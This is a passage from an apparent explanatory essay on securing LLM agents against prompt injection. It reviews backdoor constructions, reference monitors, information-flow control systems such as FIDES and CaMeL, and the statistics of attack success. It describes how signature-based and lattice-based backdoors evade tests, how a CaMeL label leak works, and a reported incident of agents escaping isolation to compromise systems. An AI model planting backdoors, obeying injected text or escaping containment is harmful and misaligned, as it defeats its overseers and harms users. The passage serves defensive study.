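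The paper's main theorem instead concerns a requirement related to noninterference. Under this requirement, if two emails mean the same thing, the model must make control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, with exactly the same probabilities. Pant and colleagues point out that a request can be worded in infinitely many ways, while training covers only finitely many. They correctly conclude from this that good results on the training examples cannot guarantee the requirement for all wordings.

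The proof then concludes that the requirement actually fails, which doesn't follow, because a model may treat a wording correctly even if it hasn't seen it before. The requirement is also so strict that a model violates it if a new wording raises the chance of a refund request from 0.010 to 0.011 percent.

Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two models, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The injected text changed the length and wording of the replies but, as the researchers acknowledge, not the decision to refuse. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, which is much better evidence that injections work.

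The theorem does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether to carry out an action. It also leaves out models that process trusted and untrusted text separately or attach a permanent label of origin to each token. A model that the theorem does not cover can still be insecure.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The shop did not train its language model from scratch, so it also depends on its supplier's honesty. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) proves that testing cannot always reveal a dishonest supplier. The paper appeared at FOCS 2022, a peer-reviewed conference on theoretical computer science.

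In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make the classifier approve any application by altering the application slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount.

One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The dishonest company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor in a test. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However,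 an engineer who inspects the classifier's structure might notice the signature check.

The second construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones. Adding the key to an input changes the network's answer.

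This result also limits robustness certificates. If an honestly trained network of this kind is robust, a dishonest trainer can produce a second network that no efficient test can distinguish from it, but for which every input has a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. Any efficient test that certifies the honest network would therefore wrongly certify the second one too. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whatever the original classifier does. However, the certificate covers only input changes within a certain radius, so a dishonest trainer who knows the radius can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes.

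The proofs are not evidence that any particular supplier has planted a backdoor. The stronger construction does not cover today's language models, whose training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor based on signatures can survive further training, but they leave open whether one from the stronger construction would.

A buyer may also be able to prevent a backdoor that it couldn't detect. If the training procedure is standard, the supplier can give a mathematical proof that it ran the procedure correctly, and the buyer can provide the random numbers the procedure uses. This requires far more computation than the training alone. It also doesn't help a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the procedure.

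### What the results support together

The proofs by Ball and colleagues and by Goldwasser and colleagues concern systems that someone deliberately built to deceive. The proofs show that queries and tests may not reveal what a model can do, so they are most relevant to buyers who cannot trust a supplier. An honest developer's model might still be unsafe, but these theorems don't show that it is.

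Glukhov and colleagues show that a permitted output does not prove that no secret has leaked, and Pant and colleagues show that correct behaviour on finitely many examples does not guarantee it on all others. Both results also apply to honest developers. The trilemma establishes less, because it covers only continuous rewriters and its basic version allows a failure that may be harmless.

A sixth result concerns the model more directly. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (ICML 2024), Wolf et al. prove that if a model produces some undesired behaviour with a small but nonzero probability, there are prompts that make this behaviour far more likely. Such prompts therefore still exist after training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it, although an attacker has to find one. The theorem does not apply to behaviour with zero probability.

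No impossibility theorem could rule out every model-level guarantee, because some already exist. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about a training record, and verification tools have proved properties of small networks. A language model that wrote the same reply to every email would be immune to prompt injection, so a general impossibility theorem would have to define how useful a model must be. None of these results does so for all tasks. Kästner's view that broad guarantees are unlikely ever to come is still plausible, but it rests mainly on past failures of defences and the lack of complete specifications.

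None of these theorems limits the check that enforces I1, because that check does not have to recognise a malicious email, interpret a reply or work out who wrote an instruction.

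## Enforcing requirements outside the model

The check that enforces I1 is a reference monitor, which compares each refund request with a fixed rule. Suppose the assistant requests a refund of $a$ euros on order $o$ to payee $p$, and let $r(o)$ be the total that the shop has already refunded on that order. The monitor passes the request to the payment service only if $a$ is positive, $p$ is the card that paid for the order, and

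$$r(o)+a\le 50\quad\text{or staff have approved this exact refund.}$$

### Three conditions for a reference monitor

The monitor must check every request, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. In the shop's original design, the payment service pays whatever the assistant's account requests. If the shop adds a monitor but leaves that account active, the assistant can still call the service directly. The shop therefore has to close the account and give the payment password to the monitor alone. The finance department's refunds must also pass through the monitor, because I1 applies to them too.

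The components that the monitor controls must not be able to alter the monitor or the data it relies on. This monitor reads the payer's card and earlier refunds from the order database, and approvals from a separate record. If the assistant could write to the database, an injected instruction could make it replace the card on file and then request an ordinary refund. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in which the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so an injected instruction could make it add entries to the list of commands that ran without approval.

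Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to check. Programmers can make mistakes even in the short rule for refunds. If they forgot to require a positive amount, a request for −100 euros would lower the recorded total and allow larger refunds later. If two requests for 30 euros arrived at the same moment, the monitor might check both before recording either, and the shop would pay 60 euros. The monitor must therefore handle requests on the same order one at a time. A reviewer can find such mistakes in a few dozen lines of code but has no comparable way to review a language model.

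The trusted computing base for I1 is everything that must work correctly for I1 to hold. It includes the monitor, the records it reads, the approval screen, the payment service and the operating systems beneath them, but not the language model.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model in every agent this way. They should make no assumptions about its behaviour or its resistance to manipulation, just as an operating system does not assume that the programs it runs are harmless. The model may even attack the monitor, so the monitor must withstand any request, including malformed ones. A more robust model still helps because it makes fewer forbidden requests, but security should not depend on it alone.

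Two older principles, least privilege and isolation, limit what an untrusted component can attempt. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs for its task. The refund assistant needs to read one customer's order, save drafts and request refunds, but not to change prices or delete records. Isolation enforces such limits by running the component in a sandbox, an environment that allows only listed connections. If the list contains only the shop's own lookup, draft and refund programs, an injected instruction to send an order record to an outside server fails because the sandbox has no connection to that server.

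The paper classifies its eleven attacks on real products by the principle that each one violated. Most attacks count under more than one principle.

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | An uploaded text file caused DeepSeek's chat service to run a script that stole the user's login token |
| Least privilege | 6 | The programming agent Devin could make its whole file system available on the internet |
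| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without checking it for control codes |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | Amp could edit its own settings |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | A browsing agent used its owner's logins and copied personal details into an attacker's page |

The smaller counts are approximate, because the paper's descriptions of two attacks include principles that its table omits. The researchers chose the attacks as illustrations, so the counts do not show how common each failure is. But in all eleven attacks, information reached or influenced something it should not have. A monitor that checks only who made a request would miss many such attacks.

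### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches a single run of a program and can stop it. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements whose violation occurs at a definite moment. Formally, every run $\sigma$ that violates a safety property has a finite beginning $\tau$ such that every run starting with $\tau$ also violates it.

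The monitor has to decide at each step using only what has happened so far. If every beginning of a bad run could still turn into a good run, the monitor must either let the bad run continue or stop some good ones.

I1 qualifies because a violation occurs when a forbidden payment goes out, and the monitor can block the payment just before that. A limit on waiting time also qualifies, because once an email has waited more than ten minutes, no later reply can be on time. "Every email eventually gets a reply" does not qualify, because a reply could always still come. However, a monitor can detect a late reply more easily than it can prevent one. Blocking an action does not produce a reply, so A1 still needs caps on the model's work and a simpler fallback.

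Checking each run on its own is not enough to enforce noninterference, which is defined by comparing runs. The greeting that tells Alice what Bob ordered looks harmless in any single run. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on one run and implies noninterference. Keeping Bob's record out of the context is such a rule, but it doesn't help when a model has to read data that may go to some places and not to others. Information-flow control handles that case by labelling data and restricting where labelled data may go.

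### Labels and how they spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system of this kind from Microsoft, called FIDES. Its labels record whether data are trusted and who may read them. When a program derives new data $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it combines their labels,

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y,$$

where the operation $\sqcup$, called a join, gives the least restrictive label that respects both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For reading permissions, the join keeps only the readers that both labels permit. If Alice and the staff may read one record, and Bob and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a text derived from both.

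A monitor can then check labels before each action. For instance, it can permit a payment only if every input to the decision was trusted, and a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains why such systems track influence as well as content. An email may cause a harmful payment even if none of its words appear in the payment request.

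A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped which part of the output. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of all the inputs. This leads to over-labelling, also called label explosion. Once the refund assistant has read one customer's email, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, and a strict policy would block every refund, including legitimate ones.

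Designers can reduce over-labelling by hiding data from the planning model. FIDES stores untrusted results in named variables and gives the model only their names. The model can write "send the contents of variable 3 to the manager" without reading those contents, so its context remains trusted. Another method identifies the inputs that influenced the output and reruns the model with only those, which gives the new output a less restrictive label.

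Some tasks also need authorised exceptions. Endorsement lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and declassification permits a stated release of secret data. FIDES can support narrow exceptions by restricting the form of an answer. For example, a separate model may read an email and return only "yes" or "no", and a policy may allow an action based on that answer. A single bit can hardly carry an injected instruction, but an attacker may only need to make the answer false. If a "yes" to "Did the vase arrive broken?" triggers a refund, an attacker who causes a false "yes" gains the price of the vase.

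Costa and colleagues acknowledge that label tracking of this kind enforces a weaker property than noninterference. It restricts the direct copying of secrets, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing that would largely mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which they consider too restrictive. C1 requires noninterference, so the shop should keep its filter on order records even if it adopts labels.

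### CaMeL and the refund assistant

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, combines labels with a plan written in advance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its two language models. A privileged model receives the trusted request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. In the shop, the trusted request would be a standing instruction from the developers to handle one complaint under the refund rules. The privileged model might turn it into this program:

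```
email = read_email()
order = look_up_order(email.verified_sender)
item  = ask_reader("Which item is broken?", email, choices=order.items)
if item: refund(order, item.price, order.card)
reply = ask_reader("Draft a reply.", email, order)
save_draft(reply)
```

The rest happens in four steps:

1. The privileged model finishes the program before anyone opens the email, so the email cannot add, remove or reorder steps.
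2. An interpreter, itself ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value. The email is untrusted. The card is trusted, because it comes from the checkout software.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and picks an item from the order. Its choice depends on the email, so the interpreter labels the item and the resulting amount as untrusted.
4. Before the refund, the interpreter checks the policy. The payee must be trusted. By an exception that the shop has authorised, an untrusted choice of item may trigger a refund, provided that I1 holds.

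Suppose a customer's email contains a forged note with instructions to refund 400 euros to a different card. This program never looks for a card number in the email, so that part of the note has no effect. A worse program might take the payee from the email, for instance because the privileged model wrote it to accommodate customers who had changed banks. The card number would then be labeled "untrusted", and the interpreter would block the refund. If the quarantined model picks a vase that cost 400 euros, the refund needs staff approval.

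Suppose a customer's 40-euro lamp arrived intact, but he writes that it is broken. The quarantined model picks the lamp, the card is the one that paid for it, and the amount is within the limit, so the shop pays. Every component has worked as intended. Labels record where a claim came from but not whether it is true. Using a hidden instruction to make the quarantined model pick the lamp would get him the same 40 euros, so the injection gains him nothing over lying. He could also manipulate the draft reply, which staff read before sending.

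The shop does not need CaMeL to enforce I1, since the reference monitor already blocks payments to the wrong payee. CaMeL is more useful for actions without such an exact rule. If the assistant could also cancel orders and write to couriers, a fixed plan would prevent a complaint about a lamp from triggering either action.

CaMeL's label tracking has gaps, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Suppose a program sets two variables, `rich` and `test`, to true. If a customer's secret balance is high, it sets `test` to false. If `test` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. It then sends an email if `rich` is true. The email goes out only when the balance is high, so it reveals the secret. When the balance is high, however, the program skips the step that changes `rich`. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when a step that runs changes that variable, so `rich`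 still counts as public and CaMeL lets the email through. This leak is hard to exploit if the attacker cannot influence the program, though a privileged model could write something similar by accident.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every step passes labels on. They proved in Lean that its programs satisfy a form of noninterference, even when a model writes part of the program while it runs. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Exceptions to noninterference must appear explicitly in the code, where a reviewer can find them.

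### Simpler design patterns

Many agents don't need a system as complex as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
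|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if he writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Have his own document misjudged |
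| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only through named variables | Manipulate what the variables contain |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The same |
| Context minimisation | The system turns a request into a query, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including a customer-service chatbot for a furniture shop. For the chatbot they suggest an action selector, perhaps with context minimisation. The refund assistant is similar, but complaints must be able to trigger refunds, so the shop cannot follow the shared principle strictly. It can only restrict which refunds a complaint may trigger.

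### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With policy checks, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and concluded that they were not real violations.

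The checks were expensive, however. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Policy checks alone stopped the attacks, but they also led to fewer tasks being completed. Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered part of that loss in three of the four environments. In the travel environment, GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so some of the loss should disappear as models improve.

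Other losses will probably remain, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow the instructions in a file, such as paying the bill it describes. An attacker could exploit an agent that is allowed to make any payment a file specifies, so a strict policy has to block the task or ask a person to approve it.

Results for CaMeL vary with the model and the tasks. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, cite a 67 percent completion rate on AgentDojo from CaMeL's original evaluation. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without its checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

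*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five defences on 15 models with public weights. It reported how many of 13,935 attacks succeeded with one standard form of injection.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | The permissions | 43.8% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of permitted tool calls | 40.1% | 435 |
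| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist | 35.7% | 214 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | A plan, while code sets the permissions | 28.1% | 0 |

Thirteen of these models have at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off their reasoning, so stronger models would probably complete more tasks. One small model failed to produce a working CaMeL program in 68 percent of its attempts.

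CapLite accepts a payment or message only if the user's own request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. If a payee appears only in an email, the program prompts the user to confirm. Because this rule holds whatever the attacker writes, it is stronger evidence of security than the zero in the table. Like CaMeL, CapLite does not protect the text of messages.

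### Policies written in ordinary language

A monitor enforces its policy even if the policy is wrong. The shop can write its rules once because its assistant always does the same job, but a general-purpose agent gets a new task with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and forbids everything else in the user's account. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its context may by then contain text from an attacker.

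Somebody has to translate each request into exact rules, and designers often use a language model for this. Xu and colleagues found that the resulting rules were both too permissive and too restrictive. The permissions that models wrote for Progent let through attacks on 14 of the 15 models, and also blocked 25 to 77 percent of the changes that agents attempted while under attack. Larger models did no better. Within one family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0 percent for the smallest model to 14.2 percent for the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more often and their permissions did not make up for this.

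*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating a request into a formal policy as an open research problem. Ideally, the two would permit exactly the same actions in every situation. But a phrase such as "do not share sensitive data" has no exact meaning until somebody lists what counts as sensitive, so nobody can fully verify that the two match.

Designers can prevent a policy from becoming looser during a task. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) give each subtask only those permissions that its parent task, the tool and the organisation all allow. No chain of subtasks can then gain a permission that the original task lacked. However, the original policy may already permit too much, and this method does not correct that.

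The monitor also has to check actions at a level where it can tell whether they break a rule. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and the position of a click does not show whether it makes a payment or runs a search. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where the two look different.

Having a second language model judge each action instead would bring back the original problem, because the judge is also a learned component, with the same weakness as the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated. A model can still be useful behind a fixed rule if it can only refuse actions. Its mistakes may then delay honest customers, but they cannot permit anything the fixed rule forbids.

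### Approval by people

When the rules cannot settle a case, the usual solution is to ask a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even attentive people may miss information hidden in invisible characters. People also turn approval prompts off. In one of the eleven attacks, a malicious support ticket led the code editor Cursor to leak secret keys from a developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had disabled approval for reading tickets or let the agent run without confirmations.

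Designers should therefore measure how often an agent needs the user's approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. Those comparisons found losses of up to 30 percent of tasks, but treated undefended agents as if they could run unsupervised. In practice, products often ask the user before every consequential action. An agent with information-flow labels needs to ask only when an action might break the policy.

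Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and gave its planning model information about the labels and policies. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. Part of the reduction comes from asking the user to endorse data instead of approving actions. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten steps.

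The researchers counted approvals in tests without attacks and assumed that users would approve every step of a successful task, so the figures do not measure how well people catch malicious requests. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because a user who endorses a malicious email approves all ten actions at once.

The shop can keep approvals rare by setting a suitable limit. If it makes 300 refunds a day and requires approval only for the 20 that exceed 50 euros, staff can examine those 20 properly. They would probably soon stop reading the requests if they had to approve all 300.

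### The objection that capable models will break out

A sufficiently capable model might find a flaw in the controls meant to confine it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI, without any outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to failures of complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege.

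The paper concludes that the designers had applied these principles incompletely, and that the incident does not show containment to be hopeless. It also points to advantages of explicit policies over a model's training. People can read the rules and check them against a specification. If the enforcement works, removing a permission never allows an action that the policy previously forbade, whereas retraining a model may bring back an old weakness.

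This reply is correct but incomplete. Known principles would have prevented a known failure, but that doesn't show that engineers can apply them throughout a large system without leaving gaps, which the paper admits is difficult. The objection is serious for agents that write and run software, because they need many tools and shared services, any of which may contain a flaw, and a more capable model will be better at finding it.

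A more capable model would have much less advantage against a narrow monitor. A refund of 400 fails a check for amounts under 50 however capable the model is, and the refund assistant can reach only a few simple programs, each of which accepts a handful of values. The model would have little to attack except the staff who approve the larger refunds, since they read the drafts it writes.

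## Measuring and accepting the risk that remains

The monitor can check the amount of a refund but not whether the vase in a photograph is broken, which is why the shop uses a classifier at all. The shop would like to add a fourth requirement:

- I2: No photograph of undamaged goods gets the label "damaged".

Only the classifier can meet I2, and nobody can guarantee that it will. The shop can replace I2 with a bounded claim, which states how often attackers with specified capabilities succeeded in specified tests. Somebody then has to decide whether the shop can accept that rate.

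### A bounded claim

Suppose the shop hires testers, gives them 300 undamaged items from its warehouse, and lets them submit up to five photographs of each. They get a "damaged" label for six items. The claim then has these parts:

| Part | Entry for I2 |
|---|---|
| Attacker's powers | Can edit or replace photographs as he likes; sees only the label; has a close copy of the classifier to practise on |
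| Attempts | Up to five photographs per item |
| Measured rate | 6 of 300 items, or 2 percent |
| Confidence | 95 percent upper limit of 3.9 percent |
| Date | 1 to 12 September 2026 |
| Version | Classifier 4.1, with the settings in use on those dates |

The upper limit is the success rate $p$ at which six or fewer successes would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{300}{i}p^i(1-p)^{300-i}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.039.$$

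The rate depends on whether it is measured per item or per photograph. The testers submitted nearly 1,500 photographs, so a supplier who counted photographs could advertise a rate of 0.4 percent from the same tests.

The acceptable rate depends on the use. Shaw arranges applications by the consequences of failure and the degree of automation, since people are less likely to notice a problem in a highly automated system. The confidence a designer needs should rise with both. A wrong label that leads to a 40-euro refund has small consequences, but no employee looks at the photograph before the shop pays. Shaw also warns that successful products accumulate new responsibilities. If the shop starts selling cameras for 2,000 euros and staff begin to rely on the label when they approve refunds, a rate that was acceptable for vases may be too high.

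### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The published success rate for a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.8 is 0.5 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63 percent. An attacker has even odds after 139 attempts and a 95 percent chance after 598, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

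The formula can overstate the danger, because a published rate is usually an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose half of the scenarios in a test can never succeed and the other half succeed 1 percent of the time. The average is again 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts on a random scenario succeeds is only 43 percent. Real results show the same effect. Against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, single attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6 percent. The lower figure should not reassure a defender much, since an attacker who can tell the scenarios apart will choose a vulnerable one, which in the invented example raises the chance of success from 43 to 87 percent.

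The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn between attempts. Suppose a fraudster starts with a 0.5 percent chance of success and learns enough from each failure to add 0.05 percentage points to his next chance. His chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts is about 45 percent, while the formula with a constant rate gives 18 percent. The calculation covers only the time until his first success, after which he can reuse the attack that worked. It also leaves out every attempt he made on his own copy of the model.

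### When no attack succeeds

Testers sometimes find nothing. If the true success rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. We look for the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So 300 tests without a success leave a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 1 percent on the success rate. At a rate of 1 percent, an attacker with 200 attempts would still have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To limit that chance to 1 percent, the shop would need a success rate below about 0.005 percent, and almost 60,000 tests without a success to support it. No number of tests can bring the upper limit to zero, which a requirement such as I1 would need.

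The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of future attacks, but attackers do not choose their attacks at random. A limit of 1 percent therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Tests are often not independent either. If 300 test emails consist of ten techniques in thirty wordings each, and all wordings of a technique tend to fail together, the shop has effectively run only ten tests. With $n=10$, the exact limit is 26 percent. Developers can also spoil a test by training the model on the attacks that succeeded and then running the same attacks again. A clean result then mainly shows that the training worked on those examples. To test the model again, they need attacks that it wasn't trained on.

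A count of tests also doesn't show how hard the testers tried. Readers learn more from a record that three specialists who knew the system's design spent 120 hours attacking the current version, and changed their attacks after each failure, than from a statement that 10,000 automated attacks failed.

### Stacked filters

A supplier may suggest that the shop put two filters in front of the assistant's model. If each misses 10 percent of malicious emails, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect only 1 percent to get past both. But the correct formula is

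$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\Pr(\text{first misses})\times\Pr(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses}),$$

and the last factor may be far larger than 10 percent. The combined rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 percent.

Suppose 90 percent of malicious emails are crude and 10 percent are carefully written. Each filter misses 1 percent of the crude ones and 91 percent of the careful ones, which makes 10 percent overall. Even if the filters err independently within each group, the share that gets past both is

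$$0.9\times0.01^2+0.1\times0.91^2\approx 8.3\%.$$

The second filter has removed less than a fifth of what the first one missed. An attacker who sends only careful emails gets 83 percent of them through.

Filters built from language models are likely to behave like this, because they learn from similar data and, like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, miss messages that look like ordinary business. A second filter may still be worth adding to stop crude attacks. To find out how well the two filters work together, the shop has to attack them together and measure how many emails get past both.

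NCSC's *Machine learning principles* recommends layers of countermeasures that include rules outside the model. If the monitor blocks every payment to a stranger's card, the combined failure rate for such payments is zero, even if both filters miss every email.

### Limiting the loss

Where a likelihood is so uncertain, it is often better to limit the damage. If an unapproved refund can cost at most $c$ euros and the monitor permits at most $m$ of them a day, the shop can lose at most

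$$L=c\times m$$

a day in this way. Suppose the shop first tries its assistant on a small part of its mail, where about 12 refunds a day go out without approval. It sets the cap at 20 and sends any further requests to staff. With 50 euros per refund, the most it can lose is 1,000 euros a day, whatever the model does.

If 1,000 hostile emails arrive in a day and a new attack raises their success rate from 0.2 to 20 percent, the expected loss without the cap rises from 100 to 10,000 euros. With the cap, the loss is at most 1,000 euros at either rate.

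If the count toward the cap resets at midnight, an attacker can collect 20 refunds just before and 20 just after, so the monitor should count refunds over any 24-hour period. An attacker can also use up the cap early in the day to make honest customers wait for staff. A smaller cap per customer makes this harder. After the trial, the shop may have 280 small refunds on an ordinary day. It would then have to either raise the cap to about 300 and accept a possible loss of 15,000 euros a day, or pay more staff to approve refunds.

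The limit covers only money that leaves through unapproved refunds. It doesn't cover large refunds that staff are tricked into approving, or a promise in a draft reply that the shop later has to honour. To find such losses, the shop can follow David C, who measures the impact of prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. With direct access to the order lookup, for example, an attacker could read the orders of the customer whose identity the mail program has confirmed. If he has broken into Bob's mailbox, he can read only Bob's orders, so the loss of confidentiality is also limited.

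David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from issuing refunds, because customers may not issue refunds to themselves. The shop deliberately makes an exception for refunds and accepts the 1,000 euros a day as the cost.

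### Monitoring

A daily limit of 1,000 euros on refunds still allows a loss of 365,000 euros if nobody notices an attack for a year. If staff compare refunds with returned goods every week, they can stop the loss after about 7,000 euros.

NCSC advises designers to plan for a sudden rise in a model's error rate, caused by an attack or a change in the data, and to decide in advance how they would detect it. They can't rely on the model to detect it. For I2, the shop could ask a random selection of refunded customers to send the damaged item back. In three months of the trial, the assistant makes about 1,080 unapproved refunds. If staff select 100 of them at random and every item arrives broken, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of false claims is about 3 percent, or 32 claims worth at most 1,600 euros.

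The $3/n$ limit is valid here because the shop itself drew the sample at random from refunds that had already gone out. Customers who fail to return an item have to count as false claims. The result applies only to those three months, so the shop still needs the daily cap for an attack that starts tomorrow.

Monitoring can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. If the shop blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, an attacker with a 0.5 percent success rate per email has a 4.9 percent chance of succeeding before the block, compared with 63 percent over 200 attempts. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because many failed injections produce a normal reply and leave no trace, and the attacker can open new addresses.

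In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should treat security failures as a normal part of operation and prepare to respond to them. They list 14 categories of threat and describe what to log for each. For injections hidden in retrieved documents, they suggest recording which documents the system retrieved, their sources and a fingerprint of each passage, so that investigators can later trace many incidents to one document. For tool results, they suggest checking for unexpected fields and for text where a yes-or-no value belongs. They also suggest counting invisible characters, which attackers use to hide words from filters.

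Some of their other signals, such as a search for commands to ignore previous rules, are as weak as any filter for known phrases. Logs of retrieved documents and tool calls are still useful in an investigation even if no alarm went off. But complete logs of emails and replies contain customers' records, so C1 has to cover the logs too.

### Retesting after changes

A bounded claim covers a specific version because a new version may behave differently. The shop has to repeat its tests when it retrains the classifier, and also when it edits the prompt, connects a new tool or changes a filter's threshold.

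Shaw gives an example of a company treating a change as too small to test. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. The damage was estimated at over 5 billion dollars. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company initially concluded that it had validated the code in February and had only released data the night before. In a system with a learned component, prompts and training examples are also data, and they change the system's behaviour at least as much as code does.

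A shop that rents its model may not know when the model changes. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn, but it still depends on the supplier's honesty. In their review of models offered as a service, Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who buys through a reseller normally cannot verify which model is answering. They compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers this problem from the customer's side. The shop can run a fixed set of test prompts every day and investigate if the answers shift, but a careful supplier could recognise the prompts.

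Published research is a poor substitute for the shop's own tests. In the same review, researchers had tested defences on live services at less than half the rate they had tested attacks. A defence that worked in a laboratory may therefore never have been tested on real traffic.

### The assurance case

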